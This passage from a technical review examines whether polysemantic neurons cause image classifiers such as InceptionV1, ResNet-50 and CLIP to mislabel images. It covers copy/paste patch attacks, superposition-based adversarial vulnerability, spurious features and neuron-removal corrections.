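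The locomotive case resembles the baseball case. A boiler and an air tank are both round, shiny and metallic, so a detector for that appearance could respond to both without combining unrelated features. Other metal cylinders, such as milk churns, would make good test patches. If they worked as well as locomotives, the supposed locomotive detector would be a detector of shiny cylinders.

### The same attacks on another network

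Carter and colleagues tested only InceptionV1. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) later tried to reproduce all nine successful ImageNet attacks of this type that they knew of, including three from the atlas work. They used ResNet18, which has a different design, and selected the patches automatically.

For each pair of classes, the program first generated artificial patches that pushed images of one class towards the other. It then searched 265,457 natural pictures for those that produced the most similar activity near the end of the network. It rejected any picture for which the network ranked the target class among its top ten answers. This filter prevents the most obvious form of cheating, in which the program turns a whale into a shark by pasting in a recognisable shark. (It isn't perfect. The program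 made hippopotamuses look like Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants.)

Each patch was 100 by 100 pixels, about 15% of the area of a 256 by 256 image. The program placed the patches at random and found working ones for all nine attacks, most with features similar to the original ones. An oddity in one trained copy of InceptionV1 is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shared training photographs or a real visual resemblance would more naturally explain why two different networks have the same weakness. But the result doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons, since two networks trained on the same photographs might learn similar mixtures.

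Casper and colleagues also found that patches work much better between similar classes. When the target was one of the five classes ResNet18 most often confused with the original, 6.9% of the 50,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the images. Between items of clothing and traffic-related objects, only one patch in 1,000 did. Their success rate subtracts the images the network assigned to the target class before the edit, which is useful for similar pairs such as frying pans and woks.

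The two classes in each of the atlas work's three pairs are similar, so fairly weak evidence for the wrong class may be enough to change the answer. A cat-and-car neuron such as 4e:55 would have to overcome a much larger difference to make InceptionV1 call a car a cat. The success rates for baseballs and noodles are therefore weak evidence of how often 4e:55 could cause an error.

### Marks on the four tests

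The edited photographs do at least provide specific wrong labels to test, which none of the neurons discussed so far has done.

| Test | Baseball | Noodles | Locomotive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Partial: a mixed-looking cell, but no identified neuron | Not met: nothing suggests a mixed neuron | Partial: a mixed-looking cell, but no identified neuron |
| Effect | Shown for the patch, not for a neuron | Shown for the patch, not for a neuron | Shown for the patch, not for a neuron |
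| Correction | Not tried on a neuron's response | Not tried on a neuron's response | Not tried on a neuron's response |
| Rivals | A shared red-and-white pattern fits as well | A context cue fits better | A shared metallic appearance fits as well |

Taking the baseball out of the photograph restores the label "grey whale", but this doesn't pass the correction test because it removes the baseball's effect on every neuron, including those that detect only seams, round outlines or white surfaces. The test requires restoring the label by removing one neuron's response to the baseball while leaving the baseball in place.

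Even if the explanation passed every test, it would explain only a manufactured error. For the error to occur naturally, a photo would need to contain a small baseball and a grey whale, or something else as easily mistaken for a shark. The network would probably label an ordinary close-up of a baseball "baseball", because the mixture that raises the shark score also raises the baseball score.

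## Images made to exploit mixed features

The baseball patch was based on a map of a whole layer, which couldn't single out a neuron. Other researchers have used descriptions of individual neurons to choose objects that should mislead a network. Others study pixel changes too small for people to notice, which may exploit overlapping features. Neither of these last two sets of experiments used InceptionV1.

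### Predicting a pasted object from a neuron's description

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Their test photographs had labels for individual pixels, covering 1,105 concepts.

For each neuron, a program marked the positions where its activity was in the top 0.5%. It then scored a formula by how well it picked out the same positions:

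score = (positions marked by both) / (positions marked by at least one)

Suppose a neuron is strongly active at 100 positions, of which 40 show cats and 40 show cars, and the photographs contain 60 cat positions and 60 car positions in total. The formula "cat" scores 40/120, or 0.33. The formula "cat OR car" scores 80/140, or 0.57, so the program would choose it over "cat". The program builds longer formulas by adding one concept at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each step.

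Longer formulas gave better descriptions. One neuron looked like a bullring detector when the program could use only one concept, but a formula of ten concepts showed that it responds to sports fields other than football fields. But the average score rose only from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, so even the best formulas missed most of what the neurons did or covered many positions where the neurons weren't strongly active.

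Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged 31% of them polysemantic. They didn't count a neuron as polysemantic just because its formula joined several concepts with OR. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which had no label in the dataset. Of the 88 neurons they didn't consider polysemantic, 28 similarly detected a single visual pattern, although their formulas listed seemingly unrelated concepts.

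The neurons in this layer feed the class scores, so the weights show which scenes each neuron supports. Someone can choose a neuron that supports the wrong scene and paste an object named in its formula into an image. Mu and Andreas reported that these "copy-paste" images, which they called crude, changed the network's answers in predictable ways.

This prediction is more specific than the atlas's because it specifies a neuron and a weight before anyone edits the photograph. But the pasted object also activates other neurons, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the chosen neuron changed the label. The neuron also may not be polysemantic. If the vertical-rails neuron supported "nursery" because of cradles, a pasted fire escape might push a street scene towards "nursery". The cause would then be a real resemblance between fire escapes and cradles, as it may be for baseballs and sharks'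 mouths.

### Generated pictures that CLIP mislabels

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated the search for misleading objects. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog". They mainly used a 12-layer version of CLIP, in which components called attention heads pass information between parts of the picture.

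Ablating a neuron in CLIP can be misleading, because many neurons store the same information and the rest of the network can compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated only the part of a neuron's influence that reaches the output directly through later attention heads, which they call its second-order effect. When they replaced this effect with its average for every neuron in layer 9, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. Accuracy was 52.3% when they instead replaced the neurons' activity itself with its average, which lets later layers compensate.

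Compensation of this kind could also distort the correction test. Removing a mixed neuron that contributed to an error might not correct the label, because other neurons could make up for its absence. A failed correction would then be weak evidence that the neuron did not contribute. Nobody has shown how much InceptionV1 compensates in this way.

A neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. To describe this effect in words, Gandelsman and colleagues approximated it by a single direction in the space CLIP uses for both images and text. They then searched for a small set of texts whose directions add up to that one. For one neuron in layer 9, the words with the largest weights were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet".

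They treat this neuron as polysemantic because it responds to both boats and cars. But its best-fitting longer descriptions include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand. The neuron may partly represent luxury, which CLIP could easily have learned from captions and which yachts and cabriolets share. (Another of its descriptions mentions a bullmastiff's neck folds, so luxury can't be the whole explanation.)

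To make misleading pictures, Gandelsman and colleagues selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that best separated two classes. They collected words linked to the wrong class through these neurons. They then used a language model and an image generator to make pictures of the right class that also contained some of the things these words named. People removed any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one. CLIP then had to choose between the two classes for each remaining picture.

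The table gives the number of pictures per 100 that CLIP mislabelled, averaged over three runs. The other columns give the results when the words came instead from CLIP's general word associations, from the neurons' effects as measured by ordinary ablation, or from 100 random neurons.

| True class and wrong answer | Second-order effects | Word associations | Ordinary ablation | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
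| Dog as deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird as frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship as automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship as truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse as automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The average success rate was about 10%, compared with about 2% for the better baselines and under 1% for random neurons. The neuron descriptions therefore contain information about CLIP's mistakes that its general word associations don't. The evidence is much stronger for dogs and deer than for birds and frogs, where the gap of three pictures is smaller than the variation between runs.

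The experiment is less informative about whether mixed features caused the errors. Each picture drew on up to 100 neurons, so the error can't be attributed to any particular one. Some words may also have been context cues. The researchers filtered out synonyms of the wrong class, but they could still have left in a word for something that often appears near cars. Heatmaps of example pictures showed that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer, which is consistent with both mixed features and context cues.

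The errors are also easier to produce because CLIP has only two classes to choose from. An image of a ship surrounded by odd objects counts as a success if CLIP scores "truck" above "ship", even if one of those objects would have scored highest on a longer list. InceptionV1 mislabels a photograph only if it ranks a wrong class above all 999 others.

### Overlap and confusion between shapes and colours

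*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, the study of coloured shapes mentioned earlier, reports a link between shared neurons and confusion in CLIP. Each of its 500 pictures contains one to five objects, with five possible shapes, six colours and five positions. One neuron responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

For each neuron, the researchers took the 30 pictures that activated it most and calculated each feature's share of all the features in them. They then selected the 1,000 neurons with the most uneven shares. Pairs of features with a high overlap score had average representations that were closer together, and CLIP's representation of a picture was more often nearest to the wrong feature's average. The researchers call this a weak correlation.

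The score may not measure overlap. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* calculates it by adding the shares of the two features over all the selected neurons. A neuron with a share of 0.15 for red and 0.15 for square adds 0.3 to the score, and so does a neuron with 0.3 for red and 0 for square. Two features could therefore get a high score even if no neuron responds to both. Adding up the smaller of each neuron's two shares would have been a better measure.

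### How many small overlaps add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong, usually by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see. Shi and colleagues list vulnerability to such inputs among the phenomena that superposition might explain.

In the interference formula, every active feature adds a little to the reading of any feature it overlaps with. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a dog detector has a threshold of 4 and that 100 other features each have a dot product of 0.05 with the dog direction. A photograph without a dog might contain ten of these features at strength 5. They give a false dog reading of 10 × 5 × 0.05 = 2.5, which is below the threshold, so the detector does not fire.

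If someone alters the pixels so that all 100 features rise by 1, each adds only 0.05 to the dog reading, but together they add 5. That is enough to pass the threshold even if the photograph had no interference before. In a real network, some overlaps would be negative, so the change has to raise some features and lower others. If the changes were random, the 100 contributions of 0.05 would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.5.

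In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) selected images that CLIP classified correctly before an attack made coordinated changes to them, and incorrectly afterwards. When they added random noise to the original images instead, CLIP still classified 98% of them correctly.

According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can cause more interference. A tiny change to the pixels can therefore grow from layer to layer, which gives an attacker more opportunities in a deep network.

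### Small networks with known features

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation in the 2022 paper that introduced their small networks. The networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled as training conditions led them to store more features in superposition.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with stronger attacks. They trained 30 networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The training data ranged from every feature always being present to each being present 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and an attack that changed the input by 10% of its usual length generally did more damage in networks with more superposition. But vulnerability dropped around the point where networks stored features as pairs in opposite directions.

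Changing how common the features are also changes the inputs, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis therefore ran the experiment in reverse, training networks partly on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. These networks had less superposition. In one pair they compared in detail, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. Many of the robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

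These networks reconstruct features and don't choose labels. Stevinson and colleagues used a task with labels, in which each input contains some evidence for every class and the class with the most evidence is correct. The correct answer can be recalculated after an attack, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

Their network squeezes the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then calculates the class scores. The most efficient small change to input i is proportional to:

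vᵢ · (w_wrong − w_true)

Here vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input, and the two w vectors are the directions it uses to score the wrong and true classes. During training, the direction for storing each class became nearly the same as the direction for scoring it.

The formula shows how evidence for an unrelated class can cause an error. Suppose, in an example adapted from Stevinson and colleagues with invented class names, that a network with two dimensions stores "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "car" as (0.71, −0.71). To make it label a dog "cat", the attacker needs to move the activity along (1, −1). The formula gives 1 for cat evidence, −1 for dog evidence and about 1.4 for car evidence, so the most effective single change is to add evidence for a car. If the network had stored "car" as (0.71, 0.71), the formula would give 0 and adding car evidence would not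 help.

Attacks found by a standard search program closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity with the predicted change was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement is expected, because the search follows the slope of the network's error, and in a linear network the formula gives that slope for any pair of classes, even if no directions overlap.

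Changing the amount of overlap is a better test of whether it causes the vulnerability. When Stevinson and colleagues made the layer as wide as the number of classes, the network stored the classes at right angles and all 1,000 attacks failed. With the width fixed at 2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. When another experiment forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's evidence unchanged.

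They also tested whether an attack on one network works on another. When the classes appeared independently in the training data, only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained from different random starts. When neighbouring classes often appeared together, the networks arranged their class directions in nearly the same way and 98% transferred. Similar overlaps might be one reason patches based on InceptionV1's errors had close counterparts in ResNet18.

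### Attacks on real image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They compared ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition.

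They said they could think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error. One possibility, though, is that robust training makes a network discard detail. Its activity might then vary in fewer dimensions and be easier to reconstruct, however much the remaining features overlap.

Ordinary images activated about 126 autoencoder features on average in the last group of layers, and images altered by a strong attack activated about 351. The interference explanation predicts this increase. But the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so some of the extra features may be active only because the autoencoders handle unfamiliar activity poorly.

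Stevinson and colleagues could control overlap directly, but only in one layer. They trained vision transformers, which are networks built around attention heads, on small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. They inserted a layer with 2 to 10 dimensions just before the class scores.

| Width of the layer | Average overlap of class directions | Match with predicted side effects | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
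|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The third column is a correlation that measures how well the overlaps in the last layer predict an attack's side effects, meaning changes in the scores of classes other than the true and wrong ones. For example, one attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". In the narrow layers, the overlaps predicted these side effects well.

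But removing most of the overlap didn't protect the network. Attacks overturned about 80% of its correct answers at width 2 and about 85% at width 10. The artificial task was therefore the only one in which attacks failed completely when the width equaled the number of classes. Overlaps in earlier layers may have caused the remaining vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

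InceptionV1 calculates 1,000 class scores from 1,024 averages, so it has enough dimensions to keep its class directions from overlapping. They might still have to overlap if the averages vary in far fewer than 1,024 independent ways. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, without adding a narrow layer. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Anyone with the Circuits model could count the dimensions in its last layer the same way.

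### When robustness and the number of features rise together

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, this training should consistently reduce superposition.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated pᵢ, each feature's share of the total activity over many inputs. The effective number of features is:

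F = exp(− Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this effective count, F, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the effective number of features when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, but reduced it when the task was hard or the network was small. They observed this pattern in several types of network, including ResNet-18, on sets of small images.

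This contradicts the claim that more superposition always means more vulnerability, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results. ImageNet is a hard task for ResNet18, and 20 dimensions is a small space for 100 features, so the decreases Gorton and Lewis found fit the pattern.

The measure also counts features without recording the angles between them. A network could gain features and become more robust if its features were arranged so that the overlaps did less damage. If it still had fewer features than neurons, the features wouldn't have to overlap at all. The result does show that the number of features alone isn't enough to judge how likely a network is to make errors through interference.

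### Marks on the four tests

The table judges the two kinds of image separately, because they give evidence about different things.

| Test | Recognisable objects added | Tiny pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Partial: some descriptions name unrelated things, but the CLIP pictures drew on up to 100 neurons | Shown for overlapping directions in small networks, not for a named neuron in an image classifier |
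| Effect | Shown for the added objects, not for one neuron | Calculated exactly in small networks; only a correlation in the transformers |
| Correction | Not shown for a neuron's response | Attacks failed in small networks without overlap, but not in the transformers |
| Rivals | Context cues and visual resemblance remain possible | Other causes of adversarial vulnerability remain possible |

Stevinson and colleagues made the successful correction in the small networks by training new networks without overlap, but the test requires removing one response to one image and leaving the network otherwise unchanged.

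The results for tiny pixel changes are also about directions, not neurons. Stevinson and colleagues proved that if the arrangements of directions in two of their small networks differ only by a rotation, the same attacks are optimal for both. Rotation can change which neurons look polysemantic without changing how much the directions overlap. A network's vulnerability to these attacks is therefore weak evidence of whether any single neuron, such as 4e:55, causes mistakes.

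### What carries over to ordinary photographs

The experiments with small networks show that overlapping features can be enough to cause an error when someone chooses the input. The same theory suggests that such errors are rarer on ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis describe interference on ordinary inputs as small, and Stevinson and colleagues explain that most features are absent from any one input. An attacker, however, can activate features in combinations that don't occur in natural data.

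Small interference could still change a photograph's label if the true class and a wrong class had almost equal scores. InceptionV1 probably gives such close scores to many photographs, especially those of similar dog breeds. Errors caused by interference may therefore look like ordinary confusions between similar classes, and be harder to recognise than a car labelled as a cat.

The pictures made for CLIP don't depend on tiny coordinated pixel changes, so similar pictures could occur naturally. But an image generator made them by combining objects chosen for their effect on CLIP, and even then only about one in ten misled it. A photographer would produce such a combination only by chance.

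Mu and Andreas also report that, on unaltered photographs, their scene classifier tended to be more accurate when the input strongly activated a neuron with a well-fitting formula (the correlation was 0.31). If mixed features cause natural errors and poorly described neurons tend to be polysemantic, we would expect this correlation. But a formula can describe a mixed neuron well by joining unrelated concepts with OR, and a neuron that detects a single thing can score badly because the dataset has no label for it. Unusual or cluttered scenes might also activate poorly described neurons and be harder to classify for other reasons.

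## Natural errors traced to internal features in other networks

The experiments described so far start with a suspicious neuron or feature and look for an image that it might cause the network to misclassify. Some researchers have instead started with photographs that a network mislabels and looked inside it for the cause. None of them studied InceptionV1's errors, and most used ResNet-50.

### Removing one neuron to correct an error

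Like InceptionV1, ResNet-50 calculates its class scores with a final linear layer. In ResNet-50, this layer's inputs are the average activations of 2,048 neurons. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) kept these neurons but replaced the final layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero. A sparse layer can use as few as 20 to 30 neurons per class with little loss of accuracy. In one comparison, it reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

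For each error, they used every neuron's value and its weights for the two classes to calculate how much it contributed to the margin. They then set the neuron with the largest contribution to zero, which corrected over 30% of the sparse network's errors on ImageNet. In a robust ResNet-50 (one trained to resist adversarial attacks), this gave the true class the highest score in 26% of the errors, or 5,673 photographs.

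This is a much stronger result on the correction test than any reported for InceptionV1. But a correction doesn't mean that the error depended on one neuron alone. Because the neurons feed the scores directly, removing one lowers the margin by exactly its contribution. As an invented example, suppose the margin is 0.4, made up of 0.9 from neuron A, 0.6 from neuron B, 0.5 from neuron C and −1.6 from everything else. A contributes the most, but removing any one of the three would make the margin negative and correct the label. Repeating the experiment with the second- and third-largest contributors would show how many of the 5,673 errors can also be corrected by removing a different neuron.

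The sparse layer also makes each neuron more important. With the ordinary last layer, the standard ResNet-50 was 58% accurate using only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, and 55% accurate using only the others. With the sparse layer, these figures were 70% and 11%. InceptionV1 has an ordinary last layer, so removing one neuron would probably correct a smaller share of its errors.

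### What people saw in the photographs

Wong and colleagues also asked online workers whether they could see what had activated the neuron. The workers looked at a photograph that the robust network had misclassified and two generated pictures, without knowing the true or predicted class. One picture showed what excites the neuron that most favoured the true class, and the other showed this for the predicted class. In a control, the second picture was for a random neuron instead.

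| Second picture | Workers said it matched the photograph | Workers chose it as the better match |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron that most favoured the wrong class | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random neuron | 16.6% | 10.6% |

In most cases, the neuron seems to have responded to something people could see in the photograph. In one error, the network used a neuron for red tips as evidence for maracas. Wong and colleagues suggested adding training photographs of maracas without red tips. Their suggestion assumes that the neuron responds only to red tips and that the error came from the link between red tips and maracas.

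They did not test whether the neurons were polysemantic, and a match can't show this either way, because a generated picture may leave out a neuron's second trigger. The 29% of cases without a match may be a better place to look for polysemantic neurons, because the neuron might have responded to something its picture didn't show. If the same share applied to all 5,673 photographs, about 1,700 would have no match. Some of these would have other explanations, such as a picture that was hard to interpret or a trigger too small for the workers to notice.

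Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for mixing. They chose pairs of classes that relied on the same neuron, such as marimba and ice lolly, and showed workers the three photographs from each class that most activated it. The workers said whether all six photographs had a pattern in common. If so, the neuron was probably detecting that pattern in both classes. If not, the neuron might be polysemantic, or the pattern might be too subtle to see.

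Workers identified a common pattern in 20% more cases when the pairs came from the sparse layer than when they came from the ordinary one. Both layers take input from the same neurons, so the sparse layer seems to rely more on neurons that people find easier to interpret. It may therefore use fewer polysemantic neurons than the original network, which would make mixing harder to find among its errors.

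Wong and colleagues also found that the network confused two classes more often when they shared more neurons in the sparse layer. Piers and suspension bridges are one such pair, but they look alike, so neurons that each detect a single shared part could explain the confusion. The correlation would be better evidence that neurons mix unrelated features if it also held for classes that don't look alike.

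### Missing buckles and blurred water

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, also started from real errors. They ran a standard ResNet-50 on its training photographs and used small decision trees to find what the misclassified ones had in common. The trees used neurons from a separate robust ResNet-50, which are easier to visualise, rather than neurons from the network that made the errors.

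The standard network misclassified 30.9% of the photographs labelled "purse". The error rate was 41.8% when a neuron that seems to detect buckles had a low value, which implies about 21% for the rest. The photographs with low values accounted for 64% of the errors. Singla and colleagues called the buckle an "overemphasized feature", a real part of the object on which the network relies too heavily.

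This is a correlation, because the study did not test whether changing a neuron also changed the label. It also points away from polysemantic neurons as the cause. Errors increased when the buckle neuron was nearly inactive, but a polysemantic neuron would cause an error by responding to the wrong thing.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used a similar method to look for spurious features, their name for context cues. They took the five most important neurons of a robust ResNet-50 for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs. Online workers judged 160 of these spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five neurons spurious.

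To measure how much other networks relied on these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the parts of training photographs that most activated each neuron. The noise was mild enough to leave the content of the photographs recognisable. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of their photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

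The experiment is good evidence that the network uses water to recognise drakes, but it turns correct answers into errors instead of correcting existing errors. The neurons again belong to a different network from the one that makes the mistakes, so researchers can use them to find a misleading part of the photograph but not the neuron responsible for the error.

Singla and Feizi also checked whether each spurious neuron responded to the same thing across the 65 photographs of a class that activated it most. Workers compared the five photographs with the highest activations to the five with the lowest, and saw the same feature in both groups for 152 of the 160 neurons. This doesn't rule out that the neurons are polysemantic, because each comparison used photographs from only one class. For example, 4e:55 would look like a pure cat detector if it were checked only with photographs of tabbies.

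### Hummingbirds without a hummingbird

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for features that can make a network predict a class even when the object is absent. They found 322 of them in 233 ImageNet classes and collected photographs to show their effect:

- Bird feeders with no hummingbird, which networks labelled "hummingbird". Some had bees on them, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class.
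- Graffiti labelled "freight car".
- Eucalyptus and other plants labelled "koala".
- Fountains labelled "fireboat", because both can have jets of water.

Neuhaus and colleagues selected these ordinary photographs from a collection of 9 million and from Flickr because the images fooled the networks. The photographs therefore show that such errors occur on natural images, but not how common the errors are.

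Each feature is a direction across the neurons of a robust ResNet-50's last layer. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues multiplied the neurons' values by their weights for that class. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the results varied most between the class's training photographs. This splits the class score exactly:

score(k) = constant + Σₗ αₗ

Here αₗ is the contribution of direction l to the score for class k. Their correction method, SpuFix, removes only the positive contributions of the directions that people judged spurious:

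new score(k) = score(k) − Σ max(αₗ, 0), summed over the spurious directions

Suppose a photograph of bees on a feeder scores 11 for "hummingbird" and 9 for "bee", and the feeder direction contributes 3 to the hummingbird score (invented numbers). SpuFix removes that contribution, which lowers the hummingbird score to 8, so the network classifies the photograph as "bee". Unlike ablation, SpuFix doesn't change the neurons' activity, which can still contribute to the scores of other classes. The same approach could remove a mixed neuron's effect on the wrong class while keeping its effect on the right one.

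Neuhaus and colleagues tested SpuFix on 100 of the features, with 75 photographs for each. They measured how often the network gave the class a higher probability on a photograph of the real object than on one with only the spurious feature. For the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised this rate from 63.0% to 76.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The improvement shows that the directions affect the class scores, but it doesn't measure how many labels SpuFix corrected. Many of the photographs may have no correct label to restore, since a feeder with no bird or bee on it might not belong to any of the 1,000 classes.

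They attribute this to the training set, where a feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and part of one in another 15%. The explanation also fits their results for ConvNeXt-L, a newer network. It scored 80.3% on the same test when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes, and 91.0% when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet in which bird feeders have their own class. The larger dataset may have helped in other ways too.

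Neuhaus and colleagues mention something that looks like polysemanticity when they discuss Singla and Feizi's method. They note that a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, and that people had therefore labelled some neurons as a real part of one class and spurious for another, even though the images looked quite different. Neuhaus and colleagues give this as a reason to study directions instead of neurons, but do not attribute any error to it.

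Even a direction can respond to more than one thing. The direction for hummingbird feeders also responds to red flowers, but probably because parts of the feeders imitate flowers.

### A tricycle's hood and an ox's surroundings

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, traced one error through several layers of a ResNet-50, which had labelled a photograph of a tricycle with a collapsible hood "rickshaw". For each of the two classes, they mapped the visual concepts the network uses and how strongly each contributes to concepts in later layers. They then divided the photograph into segments and checked which class's concepts each segment most resembled inside the network.

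The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts in the second through fourth layers studied. Kowal and colleagues wrote that these rickshaw concepts "may cause the error", and noted that other tricycle concepts, such as children, were missing. They did not test whether removing the hood's activity would change the label.

The explanation doesn't need a polysemantic neuron, since many rickshaws do have hoods. Kowal and colleagues represented concepts as patterns across a whole layer, partly because one channel can respond to several concepts. They also made a map for GoogLeNet, but it shows how the network recognises jays, not why it makes an error.

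In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examined which neurons a ResNet-50 uses to predict the class "ox". Their method describes each neuron by the average CLIP representation of the photographs that most activate it, then calculates how much the neuron contributes to a prediction. Besides neurons for horns and fur, they found neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear with oxen in the training photographs.

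To test these cues, they generated pictures without an ox. When a picture contained only one cue, its ox score was easy to distinguish from the scores of real ox photographs. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. These images were generated rather than natural, and "ox" can be in the top five without being the network's first choice. The test also varied the pictures without altering any neuron.

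The paper describes neuron 179 of the same layer in two different ways. In one passage it responds to long-furred animals on grass, and in another to Indian people. If both descriptions were right, it would be a good candidate for a polysemantic neuron. A misprint seems more likely, because the second passage is about neurons that matched none of the researchers' prepared labels, whereas the neuron in the first had matched "long fur".

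Dreyer and colleagues report polysemantic neurons in VGG-16, an older network, some of which play several roles in its decisions. They mention these neurons to explain why VGG-16 is harder to interpret, but don't connect them to any misclassification.

### When a correction points to mixing

As with the furry seat cover in the sports car, a correction alone can't tell a clean detector from a mixed neuron. What matters is why the neuron counts as evidence for the wrong class. In this invented example, a network labels two photographs "hummingbird", each because of one neuron:

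| | Context cue | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Bees on a feeder | A bicycle |
| The neuron responds to | Feeders | Hummingbird wings and bicycle spokes |
| What activates it in training photographs of hummingbirds | Feeders | Wings |
| Margin before removal | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution of the neuron | 3 | 3 |
| Margin after removal | −1 | −1 |

The corrections are identical, but the first neuron supports "hummingbird" because feeders appear in photographs of hummingbirds, and the misclassified photograph also contains a feeder. The second supports it because of wings, and the bicycle raises the "hummingbird" score through a weight that the network learned for wings. An investigator can compare the part of the misclassified photograph that activates the neuron with what activates it in training photographs of the predicted class. If they match, mixing isn't needed to explain the error.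 If they don't, the investigator still has to rule out a subtler resemblance, such as thin lines that fan out from a point.

A list of the classes that use a neuron isn't enough to show that the neuron is polysemantic. Singla and Feizi found that titis, which are monkeys, and juncos, which are birds, shared a feature for tree branches. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that supports both "mop" and "komondor", a dog with a white coat like a mop.

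The second case could also mislead their measure of polysemanticity. It sorts the photographs that most activate a neuron into two groups, averages the CLIP representations in each, and calculates:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(group 1, group 2)

CLIP may place dogs and mops far apart because they are different kinds of object, even though the neuron responds to the same texture in both. The measure helps find candidates, but someone still has to look at what the photographs have in common.

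In their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) warn that polysemantic neurons are difficult to test by intervention. They describe three common replacements for a neuron's activity: zero, its average over a dataset, and its value on another input. Zero is the simplest, but a neuron may rarely be at zero on ordinary photographs. If setting the neuron to zero removes an error but setting it to its average does not, the error would not depend on an unusually strong response.

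### The studies and the four tests

The table shows how well each study supports the claim that a polysemantic neuron caused a natural error, though the researchers did not set out to demonstrate this.

| Study | Response | Effect | Correction | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Not shown: the neurons may be clean | Shown exactly for single neurons | Shown for 5,673 photographs, in a network with a new last layer | Open: context cues and visual resemblance could explain many cases |
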